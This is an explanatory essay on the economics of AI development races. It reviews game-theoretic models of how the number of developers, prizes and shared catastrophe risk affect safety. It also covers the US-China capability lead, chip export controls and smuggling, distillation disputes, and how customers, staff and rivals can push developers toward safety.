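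They do so because no firm can stop the others. In the five-firm example, a firm that drops out still faces the risk the other four create and gives up its chance of winning. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that since a catastrophe would hit the firms anyway, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would explain why some executives warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that slows everyone would spare them a race they expect to lose money on.

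*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a starker version, in which the loss from a catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters no one from deploying. The loss cancels only if the catastrophe is equally likely whichever player deploys. In the five-firm example, a firm's spending on safety lowers the risk from its own AGI, so firms do take more care when the potential catastrophe is worse.

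Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it raises the risk only when the number of firms exceeds the critical market size. In the last column of the table, the risk falls with one or two firms and rises with four or five. This happens because a firm's speed affects when AGI arrives as well as who wins. With few firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so an earlier date is an extra reason to hurry. With many firms, each expects to lose, so an earlier date is a reason to hold back. Extra resources bring AGI close whatever any one firm does, so the date matters less to its decision. This weakens the reason to hurry when there are few firms and the reason to hold back when there are many.

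A cap on everyone's computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers, by taking away resources they would have used for safety. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a public developer that puts safety before speed, since private firms would become more cautious in response. A private firm could have the same effect if it credibly committed to going slowly.

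It's hard to know whether the real industry is above or below the critical size. An industry of five companies could be either, depending on how likely and how bad the companies think a catastrophe would be and how much they value winning.

### How much delay a developer will accept

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each new developer adds its own computing power, and still finds that developers race harder when there are more of them. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to put into capability research for the whole period. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all of them.

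Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan measures the benefit as a fall in cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks in each month. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of about 11 percent. If $V$ is the fall in cumulative hazard for each month of delay, a developer accepts another month only if

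$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of developers and $r$ is the monthly discount rate, a measure of impatience, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. $\kappa$ measures how much a head start matters. Each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a given rival by $e^{\kappa}$, so at Gan's value of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies those odds by about 2.5. $\pi$ is the prize for commercial leadership as a fraction of the industry's total value at the end. Gan assumes that the prize is three times what each developer has without it, so $\pi = 3/(3+N)$.

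The right-hand side is the threshold $V$ must reach for a one-month wait to be worthwhile to a developer. Each developer accounts for only $1/N$ of the industry's danger, so its delay lowers the total hazard by $V/N$. It loses $r$ because its profits come later, and $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ because a rival becomes more likely to take the prize. Waiting is worthwhile if $V/N$ is at least the sum of these losses. Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives the formula.

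| Developers | Impatience, $Nr$ | Prize, $\kappa(N-1)\pi$ | Hurdle per month | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A *common rule* is a limit that binds every developer at once. It delays them all together, so none loses ground to the others, and the whole fall in hazard counts as a benefit. The hurdle is then $r$, or 0.25 percent a month. When three developers race without such a rule, the hurdle for a month's delay is 33 times as high.

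None of these probabilities estimates the real danger. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose $\kappa$ so that three developers would put half their compute into research. The row for three developers is therefore an input, and only the rows for two and four are results. With four developers, research reaches the highest share the model allows, because safety always takes 5 percent, so adding a fifth developer would change nothing.

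If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead, the effect has the same direction but is much smaller. When Gan refits the model to that figure, the hurdle for three developers falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, or from 33 to about 7 times the common rule's hurdle. With the same prize, the formula then gives a hurdle of about 1.1 percent for two developers and a little over 2.2 percent for four. The difference in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule drops from 69 percentage points to 21.

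It may be more useful to concentrate on developers' incentives than on their number. In the 75 percent case, any of the following changes would lower the risk by more than removing one of the three developers would. If a head start mattered half as much (half of $\kappa$), three developers would run a 49 percent risk, slightly less than two developers run in the original contest. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the risk would be 12 percent. If developers still competed for the prize but each bore the full hazard of its own research, the risk would be 33 percent.

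### Whether a newcomer adds danger

The table above uses Gan's assumption that four developers together are as dangerous as two working at the same pace. Gan assumes this to isolate the effect on incentives. But a new developer is another organisation that could lose control of its models, so it might add some danger of its own.

Gan therefore also considers the case where each developer carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the three-developer total. The hurdle becomes

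$$V \ge 3r + 3\kappa\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\pi$$

This gives 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each developer races a little less as the field grows, because its chance of winning the prize is already small and a month's head start raises it by less. The first version had a stronger opposing effect, because each developer bore a smaller share of the hazard it created as the field grew.

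Slower developers don't make the industry safer here. In the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five, total risk rises with each added developer because a catastrophe can begin in more places. Gan doesn't claim that this holds for all values.

Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a year before the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the 2025 model, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes each of them less reckless. Polborn starts from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In the model, the technology destroys everyone if it reaches some unknown level of power. Each player chooses how powerful to make its own version. More power improves a player's chance of winning a contest with the others, but the most powerful version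 determines whether the catastrophe happens.

If risk rises in proportion to power, the least dangerous equilibrium in Polborn's model has a catastrophe probability of

$$P = \left[1 + \frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1+v/N}{a\,v}\right]^{-1}$$

where $v$ is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and $a$ measures how decisive an advantage in power is. Take $v = 0.1$, so that winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe costs, and $a = 3$, so that a player with twice a rival's power has eight times its chance of winning. The risk is 6.7 percent with two players and 6.1 percent with three.

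The reason is that a catastrophe does a player the same harm however many others die with it, while a small increase in power is less likely to win the contest when there are more rivals. This holds only if the benefit of winning is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe. Most people would accept that condition if the catastrophe were extinction.

The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of having many players. It accounts only for small increases in power, and with ten players it gives a risk of 2.6 percent. But at that level, a player who doubled its power would raise its chance of winning the contest from 10 to 47 percent, which outweighs the extra 2.6 percentage points of risk. The lowest risk at which no such large increase benefits a player is about 3.4 percent. Two players are still the worst case, but by a smaller margin than the formula implies.

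Polborn's result also depends on all the players facing the same unknown limit. If one player's version is safe at some level of power, so are the other nine, and a tenth player adds no danger as long as it goes no further than the rest. This assumption fits a limit set by a law of physics, but it fits AI less well, since one company's model may escape control because of a training mistake its rivals didn't make.

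In Polborn's model, risk depends on how much each developer wants to win as well as on how many developers there are. The player who most wants to win sets the pace for everyone, because the others gain nothing by staying behind. If a fourth player joins three others and values winning twice as much as they do, the risk rises from 6.1 to about 9.7 percent, although a fourth player like the first three would have lowered it. So a merger that removes a cautious developer and leaves the most eager one in place might do little for safety, even in models where having fewer developers is safer.

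### Publishing everything at once

Gan also describes a way to remove the incentive to race without reducing the number of developers. If every developer published all its findings about capability as soon as it made them, they would all work from the same knowledge. A developer that did more research would then bring forward its rivals' success as much as its own, so hurrying would no longer improve its chance of the prize. Its research would also raise the danger at every developer by the same proportion as it brought forward their profits, so it would weigh danger against profit as the industry would. The hurdle would fall to $r$ for any number of developers, the same as under a common rule.

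Real releases are far from this ideal. A developer that publishes after a few months keeps a head start for those months, so some of the incentive to race remains. It can also do some research in private. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish a model's weights after the model is finished, and the weights alone don't reveal everything the developer learned while training it. Their releases therefore probably reduce the incentive to race much less than Gan's result might suggest.

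Full publication would have drawbacks that the model leaves out. The findings would reach foreign rivals, as Gan points out. Criminals and terrorists could also use them, a risk the model doesn't include because the catastrophe it describes is a loss of control over AI.

### Releasing too early or too late

The race to build a technology and the decision to release it can go wrong in different ways. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have an AI system ready, which may or may not be safe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it for one period and release it later. Tests miss some unsafe systems. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and a firm that has released an unsafe one pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. The firm that releases first keeps more than half the market when the other enters.

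Suppose that each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, independently of the other. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm 4.5, so an early release loses 0.1 on average. If tests were perfect, the two firms would do best jointly by waiting. But suppose the first firm to release keeps 80 percent of the market instead of 50 percent when both systems turn out to be safe, which happens 64 percent of the time. If the firm cares equally about both periods, the head start is worth 0.64 × 0.3, or about 0.19, which is more than the 0.1 lost by releasing early. Both firms therefore release early, neither gets the head start, and each is 0.05 worse off than if both had waited.

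Similar technology makes this more likely. If the two systems are always either both safe or both unsafe, a safe firm is certain to face a safe rival later, and the head start in the example is worth 0.24. Many AI products are built on a small number of similar models, so their risks are probably related. Choi and colleagues also find cases with two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both release early. When both release early in these cases, each does so only because it fears missing out if the other does.

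Similar technology can also have the opposite effect. If each firm can learn whether its own system is safe from the other's release, each would like the other to go first. When tests are imprecise, one or both may hold back even though their joint profits would be higher if both released. As the chance that a system is unsafe increases, the firms in the model move from releasing too early to releasing too little. When that chance is high enough, neither firm releases, and neither would if they coordinated.

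"Too little" here means too little for the two firms' joint profits. If the harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best if neither firm releases in the first period, so the hesitation may be welcome. Their model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage. That is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, but not for open weights, which nobody can recall, or for a catastrophe that leaves no second period.

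### Customers, liability and politics

Customers play only a small part in most of these models. In Gan's model, a developer can move nearly all its compute from customers to research without losing anything, because the payoff counts only what it owns at the end of the takeoff period. The developer also loses nothing if its customers leave after an accident. Real developers fund research partly with revenue from customers, so a company that neglected its customers for a year and a half might not be able to afford the race.

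Choi and colleagues include liability in their model. A firm receives only part of the benefit of a safe system, so making it pay for the whole harm of an unsafe one would make it too cautious. In this model, the right liability is the total harm divided by $1 + C$, where $C$ is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of the firm's profit. If consumers gain three dollars for every dollar the firm earns, the firm should pay a quarter of the harm. This corrects the incentives of a single firm, or of two that act as one, but two competitors might still release too early. Liability can do little about the worst catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and there may be no survivors to sue it.

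None of the models includes a government that the developers can influence. A regulator may find it easier to inspect two companies than ten, but two companies that control such a technology could have great power over it. A government that let its AI companies merge for the sake of safety would have to weigh that power against the lower risk of a race, and it would still face developers in other countries.

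In Gan's and Polborn's models, no developer starts ahead, so a merger can't change anyone's lead. In reality, a merger between the two leading companies could give the new company a longer lead over the third. The closure of a company far behind would hardly change the race among the leaders.

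## How long a lead lasts and what export controls do to it

A follower gains on the leader through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's methods and results. Some diffusion is voluntary, as when Google published the transformer in 2017. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers that release their models' weights give rivals a finished model to build on, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Rivals can also train their own models on the leader's outputs, a method called *distillation*, or steal its weights and training secrets.

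Rivals can learn from a product even when its maker says little about how it works. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its workings when it released the model in September 2024, but the release proved to competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

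### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines research and diffusion in one equation. In its simplest form, with $F$ for the leader's capability and $F_B$ for the follower's,

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

Here $a$ is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts when the gap is $G_0$, the follower draws level after

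$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. This is the catch-up time. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a halted leader.

The six-month lead means that the follower, at its current speed, would close the current gap in six months. But about 80 percent of that speed comes from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, and must rely more on its own research. It therefore closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. In Gan's full model, which also lets compute grow and better AI speed up research, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

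Nobody has measured either the 12 months or the 81 percent. Gan took the length of the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply a diffusion share of 94 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent.

### What a country risks by slowing down alone

In the simple version of the model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. A leader that permanently halved its speed would therefore stay ahead, but its lead would gradually shrink from six months to about four and a half, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to just under seven.

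Gan also simulates how the danger changes when the leader restrains itself and the follower keeps racing. The simulation covers the same takeoff period as Gan's earlier paper, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It also keeps that paper's 75 percent risk for a leader at full speed, so the comparisons between scenarios matter more than the absolute risk levels. The follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.

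| What the leader does | Global catastrophe probability | Part that begins with the follower | Global probability if the danger outlasts the first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Moves compute from customers to safety, without slowing research | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
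| Lets researchers use only older AI models | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Caps its own monthly risk | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

The last two measures raise the global risk, although they lower the leader's own risk to 68 and 65 percent when Gan ignores the follower. Both slow the leader down late in the period, when its models are most capable and most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and the world spends longer with two very dangerous systems, one of them built with less safety knowledge. The pause works better because it comes at the start, before the danger is high, and the safety research done during it protects everything built afterwards. It also uses up the whole lead, since the follower catches up just as the pause ends.

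The first results column assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final stage, perhaps because its AI can protect against the other country's. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it reaches that stage too, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. A country that slows down alone may therefore gain very little if it can't affect what its rival does.

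The safety laws that American legislators have debated would require much less. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of bills that require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the tests at about $25 million, or a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1 percent of the training run. Outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1 percent. If American developers could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, this combined 2 percent would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

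Alexander also assumes that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, so losing 2 percent of compute would cause a delay of three to six days. He seems to overstate the value of compute, since evaluators in 2026 measured a lag of only four to eight months, but a lower value would only shorten the delay. Even if his estimate were ten times too low, the delay would be just a month or two.

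Alexander's estimate is weaker for delays because it treats safety mainly as an expense. A developer that stops research for a month loses up to a month of progress, however little its tests cost. Alexander also leaves out a unilateral pause, because most people who want a pause want one that binds China too. His estimate of 1 to 2 percent is therefore plausible for laws on disclosure and testing, but it is little help in judging how much progress would be lost through pacing, which Amodei and others have since proposed.

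A tenfold compute advantage would also suggest that Gan's main scenario makes the follower's own research too slow, at 13 percent of the leader's speed. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so 13 percent corresponds to having 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. A country with a tenth of the compute would do research at about 32 percent of the leader's speed. Gan calculates that a follower would catch up in 9.1 months at 27 percent and in 7.6 months at 42 percent. The United States might therefore have eight or nine months before China caught up, rather than 12.

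### American chip controls in December 2026

The United States can restrict a follower's research most directly through chips. It began limiting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. A year later, it closed a loophole for chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just below the limits, and it extended the controls to Chinese companies' overseas operations, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

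In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed this policy by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip but not the company's best, with a 25 percent fee going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had previously refused such exports by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

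Chinese companies could also rent chips from data centres in places such as Singapore when they couldn't buy them. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, an older Nvidia chip with the same processing speed as the H200. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

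Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Much of the rule's effect therefore won't appear before mid-February 2027. The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress to change that by law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new rule seems to claim this authority without such a law.

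### How many chips have reached China

Chipmakers asked for permission to sell 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved about 879,000. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects China to have compute equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2026, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investor site. The approved chips would provide at least half that much compute.

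Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very small, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. In *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, Mathur (2026) found that the government's records still listed some approved orders as "not shipped".

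Smuggling has probably supplied far more. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. Part of the evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China.

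Much of that mismatch has an innocent explanation. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues rely more on price. They think many of the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia must have contained AI chips, because those servers averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each. They sell their detailed data, so outsiders can't fully check the total. But Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, who had long said there was no evidence of smuggling to China, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believed it was happening.

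### The dispute over distillation

American companies accuse Chinese developers of making up for scarce chips by copying their models. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls this industrial espionage and says it lets Chinese developers nearly match the capability of American models at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

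The number of exchanges doesn't show how much capability the copying transferred. Arbel and Tokson mention that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly called itself ChatGPT, but a model could also pick that up from the many ChatGPT answers on the public web. Better evidence comes from a former researcher at the Chinese company ByteDance, who described distillation as a shortcut that spares developers the cost of building their own data. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of copying from that of Chinese developers' own work, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how much is attributed to copying. Methods have also spread the other way. After R1 appeared, Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

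The law on distillation is also unsettled. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation through fraudulent access is illegal, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic also wants American developers to share information about such attacks with each other and the government.

### Whether the controls have widened the gap

The measured gap has not grown steadily since the controls began, and most estimates from 2026 are close to the seven-month average since 2023. The controls may still have helped, because China might have caught up without them. They also have large holes, so the trend doesn't show how well tighter controls would work. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

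There is better evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips. Executives at leading Chinese companies have said so, and one at a large cloud provider called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to a forecast that Anthropic cites. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that several Chinese developers are now extending the time between major models from six months to a year or more. The paper takes this claim from a news report, however, and developers might release less often for reasons other than a chip shortage.

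The wide American lead on one benchmark index in late November came too early to credit to the new rule, which had been in force for only days. The Institute for Progress expected China to add compute equal to 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of it rented abroad, and one of the institute's experts thinks the rule could halve the rented part. If it does, and if the 1.3 million includes that rented capacity, China would end 2027 with about 11 percent less compute than without the rule. In Gan's simple model, this adds only about ten days to the time China needs to catch up, because the follower's own research contributes so little. The effect would be larger if China depends more on its own research than Gan assumes.

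The controls could also strengthen China's chip industry. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Alexander doubts that selling more chips to China would slow this work, because the Chinese government wants its own supply either way.

### Whether the lead could reach two years

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has stopped smuggling, restricted overseas data centres and chipmaking equipment, and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and a breakthrough from 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes remain and China is a few months behind, but it adopts AI faster and sells it cheaply around the world.

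Gan's equations give a rough way to test the first scenario. If both countries keep going, the gap settles at the size where diffusion lets the follower move as fast as the leader. With $v$ for the leader's speed, the lead in months is then

$$\text{lead} = \frac{1}{\delta}\left(1 - \frac{a}{v}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to the three leads that Gan considers, each with a catch-up time of 12 months.

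| Present lead | Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Lead if the follower did no research of its own | Lead if diffusion were half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 4.3 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 13.7 months | 16 months |

By this calculation, even chip controls strict enough to end all Chinese research would extend a six-month lead to only seven and a half months. Extending it to 12 months would require halving diffusion, and extending it to 24 would require cutting diffusion to a quarter. The United States could perhaps reduce distillation and theft by that much, but papers, job changes and the mere news that a method works would still spread knowledge.

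The formula probably understates the effect of chips because it leaves out the compute that diffusion requires. A developer needs compute to distil a model or to use a method it has read about, so a severe shortage would slow diffusion too. Anthropic also expects a compute advantage to compound as AI systems do more of the research on their successors. The formula omits this effect because it holds speeds constant.

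Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader's advances can speed up its competitors, as o1 did. The same formula supports a weaker version of their claim. If the leader doubles its speed, a six-month lead grows only to 6.8 months, because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy. Racing therefore adds less than a month to the lead, and both countries reach dangerous capabilities in about half the time.

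Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. American chip controls rely on this kind of lead, and Arbel and Tokson see chips, data centres and electricity as the most likely sources of a lasting advantage.

Others expect China to remain a close follower. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks a sustained, decisive lead is unlikely for either country and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. According to Alexander, China can accept models one or two years behind because it hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If that is right, even a two-year lead in models might not make American officials feel secure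 enough to slow down.

### What a longer lead would be used for

Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without careful testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead, because a lead gives the United States more influence. The first argument fits much of the theory on races. Anthropic supports the second with no example of a lead that made a rival more willing to talk, and a government that is two years behind might see a proposed limit as a way to keep it behind.

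In Gan's results, slowing the follower lowers risk much more when the leader uses the extra time to extend its pause. If the leader already plans a 12-month pause, halving diffusion lowers the global risk from 29 to 25 percent when the pause stays the same length, and to 18 percent when the leader extends it to 15 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lowers the risk by about one point if the pause stays the same length and by about five points if the leader extends it.

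In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American companies keep releasing much stronger models in 2028 and their lead is still growing, while democracies use the "breathing room" to write rules. Anthropic doesn't say that the United States would pause. Amodei called for pacing four months after the paper was published.

The American government has so far used its lead mostly for purposes other than safety. In 2025, with American models ahead, President Trump rescinded President Biden's safety reporting requirements, and his administration published a plan to win the AI race by removing regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. The administration also gave up part of the lead in return for export revenue when it allowed H200 chips to be sold to China. Another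 administration might decide differently.

A single American company can't safely use the country's lead over China to slow down for safety work, because its domestic rivals would overtake it long before China caught up. To use the lead this way, the American companies would have to slow down together.

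## How rivals can make developers safer

Rivals can draw customers and employees away from a careless company, though they can overtake a cautious one. Competition also means that engineers outside a company understand its product well enough to find fault with it. All these pressures depend on somebody noticing the carelessness, and most of them weaken when the harm falls on people who neither buy the product nor work for its maker.

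### Customers who can leave

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from a standard result in the economics of product safety. When buyers know how dangerous products are, they avoid the more dangerous ones or pay less for them, so a company that expects to sell to them for years has a reason to make its products safe. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

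Some AI customers, such as programmers who use OpenRouter, can switch to another company's model immediately. If a coding assistant deletes files or leaks passwords, its users will probably notice within days and try a competitor. Switching is harder for a business that has built its software around one supplier's tools, and if that supplier were the only one at the frontier, switching would also mean accepting a weaker model.

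But buyers can observe only some kinds of safety. As Askell and colleagues point out, buyers can't evaluate aviation software directly, and neural networks are hard to interpret even for the people who build them. Buyers can learn about frequent, minor failures by waiting to see what goes wrong, but waiting is no use when a failure is irreversible. A buyer can learn in a week that a model invents sources, but could use it for years without learning whether it would help a terrorist. Buyers therefore push developers towards reliability much more than towards preventing rare disasters.

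Informed customers can even make things worse if other people bear the harm. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe the exhaust. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Leniency rose with each additional competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time. Differences between the cars probably don't explain this, because competition had a larger effect on the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate.

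AI users are sometimes in the same position as those drivers. Many dislike refusals, so a company that removes them may gain customers while other people bear the added risk. The study also suggests a risk in outside testing of AI models. If developers can choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators will compete for business from companies that want to pass.

### Reputation and staff

An accident can make people distrust a company even if it didn't harm them. Askell and colleagues expect unsafe products to damage a company's reputation and perhaps bring lawsuits and burdensome regulation. The threat to its reputation encourages a company to be safe only if outsiders can trace the harm to it, which is hard when the damage is diffuse, as when AI-generated text gradually makes people trust online sources less. The company must also care what people will think of it in a few years. A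 company that expects a sudden breakthrough to put it far ahead of everyone has less reason to care, because its success would no longer depend on customers' approval.

A researcher who objects to a developer's methods can leave for a rival. If there were only one developer, that researcher could only stay and argue or give up frontier work. Employees know things that customers don't, such as which tests the company skipped before a release. Experienced researchers are also scarce, so a company that loses them over safety loses capability too. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a rival developer. But this pressure requires a second employer that is both at the frontier and noticeably more careful, and staff who can afford to leave.

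Leaving a careless company also has drawbacks. The company loses the people most likely to object to its next decision. If they start their own company, the race gains a competitor, which increases the danger in most models of AI races.

### Rivals as critics

AI developers have the skill to find faults in their rivals' models and a commercial reason to look for them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge the West's leading AI efforts, lists this scrutiny among the ways competition can produce a "race to the top". Companies may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and that research helps the rivals too.

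OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in 2025 by testing each other's public models and publishing the results. A rival can normally get access to a model only after its release, so it can't warn anyone about unreleased models. Companies that train their models in similar ways may also miss the same problems. And since a competitor gains from exaggerating the problems it finds, customers need a neutral way to check its claims.

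One company's practice can become a standard for the rest. If a developer publishes safety tests with every model, large customers and legislators may start to expect them, and its rivals then have to do the same or explain why not. This works best for practices that outsiders can see and compare. Otherwise a company can publish a similar-looking safety report with weaker tests. Standards can also weaken, because each company that drops a burdensome practice gives the others less reason to keep it.

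Askell and colleagues compare two attempts by American industries to regulate themselves. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, inspects plants and spreads good practice, while chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider INPO more successful. A likely reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties.

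### Raising the minimum

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because customers, courts and regulators hold drug companies responsible for much of the harm they cause. Together these pressures raise the minimum level of safety that competition can push companies down to.

They describe the problem as a game between two companies, each of which can develop its AI responsibly or cut corners. Let $a$ be a company's payoff if both are careful, $b$ if it alone is careful, $c$ if it alone cuts corners and $d$ if both do. If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability $p$, care is the better choice when

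$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

Companies therefore find it easier to cooperate when they trust each other more (a higher $p$), gain more from mutual care (a higher $a$) or lose less from being careful alone (a higher $b$). Cooperation is also easier when a company gains less by exploiting a careful rival (a lower $c$) or when mutual carelessness is worse for both (a lower $d$).

Some invented numbers show how outside pressure and trust work together. Let $a = 5$, $b = 0$, $c = 6$ and $d = 2$. Cutting corners then pays whatever the rival does, although both would prefer mutual care. Now suppose that lost customers, fines and lawsuits cost a careless company an amount $k$, so that $c$ becomes $6-k$ and $d$ becomes $2-k$. The condition simplifies to

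$$p > 2 - k$$

At $k = 1$, no amount of trust in its rival is enough to make a company careful. At 1.5, a company will be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, and at 1.8 it needs only a little over 20 percent confidence. Above 2, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is what matters, so if customers and regulators detect only half of all careless behaviour, the penalty for each detected case has to be twice as large.

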